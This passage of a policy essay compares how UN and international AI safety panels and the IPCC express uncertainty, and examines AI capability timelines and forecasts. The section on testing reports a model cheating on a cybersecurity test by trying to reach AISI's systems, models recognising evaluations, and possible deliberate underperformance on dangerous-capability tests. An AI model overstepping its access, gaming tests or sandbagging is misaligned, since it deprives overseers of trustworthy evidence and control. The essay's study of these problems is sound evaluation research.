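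Governments have begun to collect their own data. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years in fields that include cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It can examine models from competing companies, sometimes before release. But some tests require more than being able to question a model. For example, researchers can train a program to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. The UN Panel notes that independent evaluators can use this method on closed models only if developers give them deeper access.

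### Tests can mislead in both directions

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that shows how the evaluation gap can arise. An AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it in a real project. An automated test that only ran the code would have counted it as a success. Having test questions in the training data can also inflate scores. Developers could reduce this problem by checking for such overlap, but most do not track it or do not disclose it.

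Missing a dangerous ability is a more serious mistake than overestimating one. A test shows what a model did with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of computing power, and a user may later find a better combination. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Users can also increase a model's effective abilities after the evaluation by giving it more computing power for each question. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. The UN Panel similarly treats older results on AI research tasks as a minimum, because models have improved since.

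Cheating by models can also distort scores. Researchers at AISI built an automated monitor to detect it in their capability tests, and they describe its count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some cases. In their most striking example, they had accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and it would not have shown up in the model's score.

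When benchmarks overstate what AI can do, a panel that trusts them may expect AI to take over ordinary work sooner than it will. The panel will notice a dangerous ability too late if tests miss it. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different abilities.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators face a further problem when a model realises it is being tested. The UN Panel calls this "evaluation awareness" in its report and cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated".

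The most recent British figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

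The 96% figure undermines the assumption that the model would act the same way if it believed nobody was testing it. Without that assumption, good behaviour in a test isn't reliable evidence about real use. The figure doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, or how well the model can tell a test from real use. Measuring that ability would also require knowing how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, since a model that suspected one everywhere would score close to 100% without any skill at recognising tests.

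A model that recognises a test could also deliberately do worse on it. The UN Panel warns that this might happen on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on someone's instructions or without the model being told to. If test scores then stopped rising, a panel with access only to the scores could not tell whether progress had slowed or models had become better at hiding what they can do.

Researchers have some ways to respond when models recognise that they are being tested. They can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, although the UN Panel cautions that this helps only if the reasoning is legible and reflects what the model is really doing. They can build longer and more realistic tests, but these are expensive, and few organisations have invested enough in them. They can also study how systems behave after release, through usage data and the incident databases that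 the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain. Evidence from real use avoids the problem, but it becomes available only once people are exposed to the system.

### How independent is the agreement between the panels?

The two panels agree on many of these points, but in several cases the UN Panel is repeating the Safety Report, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The UN Panel's report for the United Nations cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report seven times, under two separate entries in the reference list. These citations cover the role of extra computing power in recent progress, the evidence dilemma, and the weaknesses of current governance. The Safety Report is also the source for the statement that safety depends on developers' goodwill.

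The panels share people as well as references. At least five of the UN Panel's 40 members have contributed to the Safety Report. Bengio led the 2025 edition, Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee for it, and Hoda Heidari was one of its writers. The computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to both full editions. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee for the 2025 edition.

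The panels overlap in membership, and they also depend on much of the same data. Both use trend data from the research group Epoch AI and describe the progress of AI agents with METR's time horizons. Both also report that agents do better than people on two-hour AI research tasks but worse on eight-hour ones. If METR's tasks turned out to be a poor guide to real work, both accounts of how fast agents are improving would be weaker.

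The UN Panel's agreement with the Safety Report still has some value. Most of the Panel's members have no listed role in either full edition of the Safety Report, and many work in fields far from AI safety, such as health or children's use of technology. They could have rejected the Safety Report's account and did not, at least as a group. They also had about six months of newer evidence. Their agreement makes it less likely that the Safety Report reflects only the views of a small group around Bengio, but it adds little evidence about whether the underlying measurements are right. To check those measurements, governments need organisations that run their own tests. AISI is one of the few that can do this before a model's release, though it also helps to run the Safety Report.

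## How do the reports express uncertainty, and how does climate science do it?

Until governments have more measurements of their own, they depend on the panels to state their confidence clearly. The AI reports mostly express uncertainty in ordinary words, such as "plausible" and "most experts". The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary with published definitions, and researchers have spent nearly twenty years testing how well it works.

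### The IPCC's two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, describe two separate scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence is a judgement about whether a finding is valid. IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for choosing the level, and "high confidence" doesn't stand for a probability of 80% or any other figure.

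Likelihood is a probability expressed in words. It can come from statistics, from models or from the judgement of experts.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can add "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so a reader who sees "likely" can't tell whether it means 70% or 95%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a narrower numerical range to any of these words when authors know enough to give one.

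The evidence limits which terms authors may use. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. When they know the direction of a change but not its size, they give a level of confidence if they can. They should assign a likelihood to a single event only when their confidence is high or very high. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, because the phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%, which is itself a finding. For every key finding, they must also write a "traceable account" in the chapter explaining how they judged the evidence and the agreement.

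Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to settle on a shared view and then become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it. They encourage authors to report on improbable outcomes that would do great damage, since risk depends on consequences as well as probability.

The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, reports "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse" of the Atlantic's main system of ocean currents "before 2100". This finding gives an event, a date and a level of confidence, but no probability.

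### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the terms as the authors intend. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, they gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the authors had in mind and gave a lowest and a highest value. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range next to each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

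The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Of the readers who saw only the sentences, 3% gave a range entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who also had access to the table. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers in the text, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing ranges beside the words lowered the medians to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". It also cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

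Readers' trouble with the negative terms may come partly from the design of the experiment. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as "will not continue", and readers find double negatives hard to follow. Double negatives can't explain the results for "very likely", though.

Budescu's team later repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Only 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, or 40% when they also saw the numbers (FERN, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*). *Lost in translation*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's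 definitions and varied more. A UN panel writes for 193 member states, so it can expect the same difficulty.

Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range beside the term and moving the range's boundaries closer to everyday usage. Two IPCC authors quoted by Verma, Howgego and Padma disagreed about whether to change anything. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had attended the launch of a recent report and none had seriously objected to the wording. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood it, since people who misread a common word rarely notice.

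Specialists misread the terms too. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) examined five regional assessments that used the IPCC's 2013 sea-level figures and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. The IPCC's authors meant that sea level had about a two-thirds chance of staying within their "likely" range, but four of the regional teams took it to be a 90% chance and the fifth took it to be anywhere from 66% to 100%. The IPCC's authors were partly to blame, because they had put an important explanation in a footnote. Ministers reading a report with no published scale will probably do worse than these teams of coastal scientists did with one.

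### "Plausible", "likely" and "most experts"

In the executive summary and introduction of the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define "emerging risks" and "systemic risks", but not "plausible" or "likely". Many officials will read little beyond those pages. The UN Panel likewise warns that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" without saying by how much.

In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 it is "plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They give no probabilities, so someone who thinks dramatic acceleration has a 5% chance and someone who thinks it has a 60% chance could both agree with the statement. The three possibilities also cover nearly everything that could happen, so almost no outcome in 2030 would show that the statement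 was wrong.

The introduction also says that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". It doesn't say which experts these are, whether anyone surveyed them, or what the rest think. The prediction has no date, and even a very small improvement would make it come true.

The third phrase is that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%, but here a reader has to guess the probability. The phrase also gives no date, so a government planning its schools and pensions can't tell whether the writers mean 2030 or 2060. The writers are more helpful about the consequences. They describe two camps of economists, one expecting new jobs to offset the job losses and the other expecting lower employment and wages.

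The panel could write the statement about 2030 in the IPCC's form, but it would need much more information. It would first have to choose a measure, such as the time horizon at a 50% success rate, and then decide what counts as dramatic. The figures in the October 2025 update imply a doubling roughly every four months, so the panel might choose a doubling in under two months. The sentence could then read: "It is unlikely (0–33%) that the time horizon of leading AI agents will double in under two months at any point before the end of 2030."

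"Unlikely" is only a placeholder here. To justify it or any other term, the panel would have to agree on a probability, explain where it came from, and state its assumptions, such as continued investment in data centres. The panel would also need high confidence, because this is a single event, but the evidence probably doesn't support that. IPCC authors in this position would use only the two basic ratings and write something like "limited evidence, low agreement" that progress will accelerate dramatically before 2030. A minister would learn more even from this than from "plausible", because it makes clear that there is little research and that experts disagree.

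### Should a panel give probabilities?

The strongest practical reason for using numbers is that governments have to decide how much to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 2%. If a panel says only that the loss is "plausible", the government can't tell whether the chance is above or below 2%.

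Numbers also let readers compare one edition with the next. If a panel put an event at 10% one year and 25% the next, readers could see that it had become more worried, whereas the word "plausible" might appear in both editions. Readers can also check numbers against what happened. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Readers can tell whose judgement to trust by comparing scores over dozens of forecasts, though one event proves little.

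There are also good reasons to be cautious about using numbers. Budescu and his co-authors favour numerical ranges, but they hold that a statement should be only as precise as the evidence behind it. A single figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Verbal terms let authors who disagree accept the same wording, and they show readers that no single value sums up what is known.

In climate science, authors can often start from models of physical processes. For AI, nobody has an accepted model for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from computing power or test scores. Kopp and colleagues use the word "ambiguity" for cases in which analysts can't agree on how a system works or on which probabilities to use. They point out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs a well-defined probability distribution, so it is hard to apply when there are several competing ones. The calculation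 with the $1 billion safeguard would then give a different answer for each expert's probabilities.

Probabilities are also harder to interpret when the event is poorly defined. One IPCC sentence in the 2009 experiment was about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, and Budescu and colleagues noted that people may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt before they consider its probability. They advise authors to attach probabilities mainly to clearly defined events. The AI reports don't all define loss of control in the same way, so a probability for it in one report might not be comparable with a probability in another.

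The executive summary of the 2026 Safety Report gives no probability for loss of control or any other catastrophe, but some individual researchers do. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade is above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate specifies both the event and the time frame, which most of the panels' phrases do not.

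But an estimate like this is almost impossible to check. If humanity survives the decade, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores would look excellent, although the two forecasts would have supported very different policies. The estimate is also one person's judgement, and a panel that adopted it would give it the authority of a scientific finding without having any better evidence.

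A panel could publish the spread of estimates instead of giving a single number or none. The IPCC's 2021 report did this for sea level, using a method called a probability box. It took several probability distributions, each from a different method, and reported a range from the lowest 17th percentile among them to the highest 83rd. This range contains the interval between each distribution's own 17th and 83rd percentiles, which holds 66% of that distribution's probability. Every method therefore gives at least a 66% chance that the true value lies within the range, even if the methods' estimates otherwise differ widely.

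Suppose three methods forecast that an AI milestone will arrive in 2028–2031, 2029–2036 and 2031–2050, each with 66% probability. The combined range of 2028–2050 would look less precise than any one forecast, but governments could see from it how much the forecast depends on the choice of method.

Panels could reasonably start with probabilities for narrow, measurable outcomes, such as a score on a named test by a given date. The Safety Report already uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which is a step in this direction. A collective probability of catastrophe would be hard to defend, but a panel could ask its members for private estimates and publish the full spread without names. On the UN Panel, this would show the disagreements that readers can't see under its "broad consensus" rule.

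### The ice sheet missing from the 2007 range

Panels that write by consensus may also leave out the worst possibilities because their members can't agree on them. The best-known example is the IPCC's treatment of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Most of the ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. It contains enough water to raise global sea level by about 5 metres. Scientists have warned since the 1970s that it might break up quickly and that they had no good way to predict when.

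The first three IPCC reports, from 1990 to 2001, left rapid ice loss out of their sea-level tables. They called a major contribution from it during the 21st century "unlikely" in 1990 and "very unlikely" in 2001. Then observations began to contradict the models. In 2002, for example, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up.

The 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. In its summary for policymakers, the scientists labelled this range "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" and wrote that they could not rule out larger values. In the full chapter, they estimated that faster ice loss might add up to 17 cm, which would have raised the top of the range to about 76 cm. They kept this estimate separate because they could not say how likely it was.

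*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that the published figures then stuck in policymakers' minds. In passages that Grist reprinted, the paper observed that the range was narrower than in 2001 and its upper end lower, even though scientists had become less sure about the ice. The assessment could have used other evidence, such as past trends or a formal survey of expert judgement. The paper also cited an earlier failure, in which assessments of the ozone layer before 1985 played down chemical reactions that were missing from the models and turned out to cause the ozone hole.

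Oppenheimer, who had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, gave an example of the effect in an interview with Peck (2007). The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg was touring the United States, using the published range to argue that sea-level rise was no great problem. The IPCC had mentioned the possibility of a much larger rise, but not alongside that range.

Other scientists defended the report. India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises a letter to *Science* that accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of "several misleading statements". According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, Solomon and colleagues argued in 2008 that the report had openly stated that no consensus was possible on the size of rapid ice loss. The report does say this. Some people called it courageous to refuse to give a "likely" range that the science could not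 support. A few careful users also noticed the caveat. For example, a British assessment in 2009 included a high-end scenario for contingency planning.

Later research suggests that the omission had partly social causes. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, attribute it to new information, but also to how the IPCC selected its authors and how they worked together in writing groups. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) see a wider tendency among scientists to err "on the side of least drama", which they trace to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism. Oppenheimer co-wrote both studies and the 2023 review by Kopp and colleagues, so these papers don't independently support his original criticism.

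The IPCC changed its approach in stages. In 2013 it gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise again, with a caveat that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. In 2021 Allan and colleagues gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high, with medium confidence. In the same paragraph they wrote that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", marking it as low confidence, and they drew it as a dashed line on the main chart. The IPCC calls such cases low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, and describes some of them as "storylines", or accounts of how they could happen. The figure near 2 metres relied on an ice-sheet model with a disputed mechanism and on a formal survey of experts, one of the methods Oppenheimer had recommended in 2007. The figure appeared in a summary that governments approve line by line, so approval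 doesn't always remove alarming findings.

The case therefore supports part of the criticism. Consensus kept the extreme outcome out of the widely quoted number, although the report still included it. The case also shows a risk in having AI panels use calibrated terms straight away. The 2001 report overstated what scientists knew when it called rapid ice loss "very unlikely", and six years later the next report concluded that nobody could assess its likelihood.

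The 2026 Safety Report has nearly the opposite fault. Bengio and colleagues openly mention dramatic acceleration in the same sentence as a plateau, but they don't help readers weigh the two. They could give acceleration a separate estimate with a size, a date and a low-confidence label, as the IPCC did in 2021 for the ice sheet. This would be harder than for the ice sheet, where the amount of ice sets an upper limit on the damage.

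## What do they say about how soon AI will become much more capable?

The sentence about a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration summarises a chapter of the 2026 Safety Report on what AI might be able to do by 2030. Bengio and colleagues extend past trends there, present four scenarios from the OECD, and report what forecasters expect. None of these methods yields a single date. Together with the OECD's own calculations and a survey from spring 2026, they give possible dates from 2027 to the 2060s and beyond for AI that matches people at most non-physical work.

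### Trends in computing power

Developers have improved AI mainly by using more computing power, more data and better algorithms. For the largest models, the computing power used in training ("compute") has grown about fivefold a year, and the amount of training data about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate this gain at about threefold a year, though the underlying studies are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. The gains multiply, so fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency have the same effect as fifteen times more compute. Forecasters call this combined measure "effective compute".

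These inputs matter because of scaling laws, which are consistent patterns in how performance improves as models grow. When developers use ten times more compute, scores on many tasks improve by a predictable amount. The pattern has held from small research models to models about a million times larger, but nobody has shown that it must continue. Scaling laws also predict technical scores, not how useful a model will be. For example, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 model even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

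The chapter gives three figures for the growth of training compute by 2030: 125-fold in the box of key information at the start, roughly 3,000-fold in the main text, and 10,000-fold in a technical supplement. These seemingly contradictory figures may differ because they count from different years. The 10,000-fold figure counts from GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. At the fivefold annual rate, five years of growth gives 5⁵ = 3,125, which fits a count from 2025 to 2030. Three years gives 5³ = 125, so the smallest figure may count from models expected in 2027.

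The 125-fold figure could also be the growth still to come before models reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, leading models would have used about 80 times as much as GPT-4 by late 2025, and another 125-fold increase would bring them to 10,000 times. The writers don't show their calculation, so this is a guess. An official who reads only the box will expect far less growth than one who reads the whole chapter.

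The efficiency figures have a similar problem. According to the chapter, if algorithms improve at the upper end of current estimates, a model in 2030 could match an earlier one with 10 to 100 times less compute. But a sixfold gain every year for five years would cut the compute needed by a factor of nearly 8,000, and even a twofold annual gain would cut it by a factor of 32. Regulators need to know which figure is right, because a law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would start to miss dangerous models much sooner at the faster rate.

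### Time horizons

Compute is only an input, so both panels use METR's time horizons to describe what AI agents can do. METR assembled 170 tasks in software and research, from quick bug fixes to features that take days to build, and estimated how long skilled people need for each. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method, includes the example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

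In 2019, the best AI models could complete half of software tasks that take people a few seconds. In 2025, they could complete 80% of tasks that take 20 to 30 minutes, half of those that take about two and a half hours, and fewer than a quarter of those that take four hours. The task lengths they could complete at 50% and 80% success rates both doubled about every seven months over those six years. If that continues, Bengio and colleagues expect AI agents to complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 or 2028, and several days by 2030.

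Suppose that at the end of 2025 an agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and a government wants to know when it will do as well at tasks that take a 40-hour week. The week is 80 times as long as the half-hour, so the length of task it can handle has to double about 6.3 times. If each doubling takes seven months, this takes 44 months, until about August 2029. If each takes four months, it takes 25 months, until about January 2028.

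The dates also depend on the starting point. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). From there, the horizon must double 3.7 times to reach a 40-hour week, which moves the dates to about July 2028 or August 2027.

The two rates in this example are the ends of the range in the UN Panel's report, "every four to seven months". The panel's chart shows a doubling every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives similar doubling times of 196 days over the whole period and 131 days since 2023. The speed-up also appears in an index that Epoch AI builds from about 40 benchmarks, which the panel reproduces. The index rose by 8.1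 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards.

The faster rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers. Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it very quickly. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. The essay forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The OECD's scenario paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports an estimate that fits this argument. Compute for training models to reason had been growing tenfold a year, and it would probably reach the limit in 2026 and then grow about fourfold a year.

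METR's measure has other limits. Few employers would accept a worker who fails one task in five, so an 80% horizon overstates the work a company could safely leave to an agent. The evaluation gap also applies, because the tasks are more clearly specified than most real projects. The newest models fail so few of METR's tasks that there is little data to show how their success rate falls as tasks get longer, and a handful of results can change the estimate by hours.

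Progress in software doesn't show how fast AI is improving elsewhere, so a forecast for programming may be wrong by years for driving. In the METR data that Hobbs and colleagues use, the 50% horizon doubles every 2.5 months for science questions but only every 20 months for self-driving cars. For using an ordinary computer by looking at the screen, the horizon was under two minutes in 2025, though it was doubling every four months.

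### The OECD's four scenarios

Trends last only as long as their causes, so the panels also need a way to describe what happens if those causes change. The 2024 interim report and the 2025 edition of the Safety Report described slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as possibilities. For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team worked with the OECD on four scenarios, which describe what AI could do in 2030 and what would have to happen first.

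| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What would bring it about | Assumption about time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks of a few hours quickly but unreliably, with detailed prompting and checking | Larger models stop paying off, investment falls, or no major new algorithm appears | Level off at twice their 2025 length |
| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks of hours or days | Reasoning skills transfer poorly to new subjects, and lower returns put investors off | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before |
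| Progress continues | Act as expert collaborators on tasks of up to a month, towards goals that people set | Compute and data keep growing, and developers fix weaknesses such as poor memory | Keep doubling at the 2025 rate |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, while robots mostly still lag | Continued growth, new breakthroughs, and increasing help from AI in building AI | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before |

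Each scenario has a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020.

Hobbs and colleagues built the scenarios from research published up to October 2025, interviews with nine experts, and standard foresight methods such as mapping the forces behind a trend. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The rules in the last column are a supplement meant to make the scenarios more concrete. The paper also rates AI in each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, AI scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress accelerates,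 AI reaches 4 on two physical abilities and 5 on the rest.

The interviews are less independent of the Safety Report than they look. Seven of the nine experts are the report's chair or senior advisers, and an eighth works at AISI, which helps run its secretariat. Only the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro has no listed role in the report. So when Bengio and colleagues cite the OECD's scenarios, they are partly citing their own team's views.

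Under the acceleration rule, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the time horizon would become infinite in under six years. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the second takes 6.3, the third about 5.7, and so on, and the total always stays below 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the limit would be about 23 months. The date therefore depends heavily on this percentage, and Hobbs and colleagues call their choice of 10% "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the fourth scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30% and in 2034 at 3%. Without any acceleration, it could still arrive by 2037 if compute and energy allow.

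The units in the extrapolation are also easy to misread because they count all 24 hours of each day. The paper treats a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take a full-time employee more than four months to work. Likewise, the "2 days" of software work that AI can do in 2030 if progress slows are about 48 hours, longer than the working week in the example above. So even in this scenario, the second-lowest, AI agents complete a week's programming about half the time by 2030.

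Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the four scenarios because they consider the uncertainty too great. They judge that the evidence can't rule out any of the four, and they stress that other scenarios are possible, such as AI improving rapidly until 2027 and then reaching a plateau.

When the paper's interviewers asked the experts what level of performance they expected in 2030, the answers matched "progress slows" and "progress continues", although some experts also found the extremes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues argue that some improvement in algorithms before 2030 is likely, which counts against a complete stall. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists as a key finding that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". Bengio and colleagues left the experts' expectations out of their summary of the scenarios and wrote that there is little consensus on which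 path is most likely. A minister who sees four scenarios of equal length may give each a 25% chance, although the experts' answers favoured the two middle ones.

The UN Panel is even less specific about timing. Its report sorts future progress into "short", "medium" and "long" term stages but attaches no years to them. The panel expects the field to move from today's reasoning models to networks of agents and "ultimately" to self-improving systems, but a government preparing for that last stage can't tell from the report whether it has five years or thirty.

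### What forecasters expect

The chapter's only probability of acceleration comes from a small pilot survey reported in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI would then make a year's worth of progress every four months. If effective compute normally grows fifteenfold a year, as the Safety Report's rates imply, it would have to grow about 3,400-fold (15³) a year.

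The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought it unlikely that developers could build data centres that much faster, and expected any acceleration to come mainly from post-training.

The forecasters also gave estimates assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. Bengio and colleagues write that the estimates then "increased to 18%", but this is the superforecasters' figure. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%. METR infers that the superforecasters and experts mostly disagreed about whether AI would become that good, and that watching whether it does would settle most of their dispute about acceleration.

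This may be right, but the experts' answer is strange, because AI that can outdo researchers for a month at a time should make an acceleration in research noticeably more likely. With only eight experts, one or two unusual answers could produce this result. The experts did think acceleration was more likely than not under a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agrees AI can replace human researchers.

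The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The survey asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For each of the four events, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. METR warns that the experts were not a representative sample and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the 20% figure is a weak basis for policy.

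The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a much larger survey, will follow the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A published median shows neither, so a minister who consulted a single expert from the panel might hear a date very different from the median, and that expert would not be sure of it.

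In spring 2026 the survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

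The years apply only if AGI arrives this century, so each probability has to be multiplied by 0.8. This gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% (rather than 50%) by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers. The question was also about the year in which most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. The institute had to correct its description of an earlier LEAP question with a similar design, because forecasting what other panellists will think differs from forecasting what will happen.

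Panellists in the same survey also estimated when an AI model would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings, or about 17 months at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, so the trend points to the autumn of 2027. The median expert must have expected progress to slow a good deal, or doubted that the trend could continue at all.

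Some forecasters trust the trend much more. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* suggests a median of about three years to AGI at the current rate, even though it predicts a slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a group whose original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate programming, reports slightly shorter timelines than before. Forecasters differ mainly in what they think the software results show. Those who see them as a sign of general ability expect AGI soon. But the LEAP definition covers every non-physical occupation, including many in which AI has far less data to learn from and no automatic way to check its work.

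Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's panellists also raised their ratings of how important AI would be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Level 8 stands for a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Even so, Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

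### What could slow progress down

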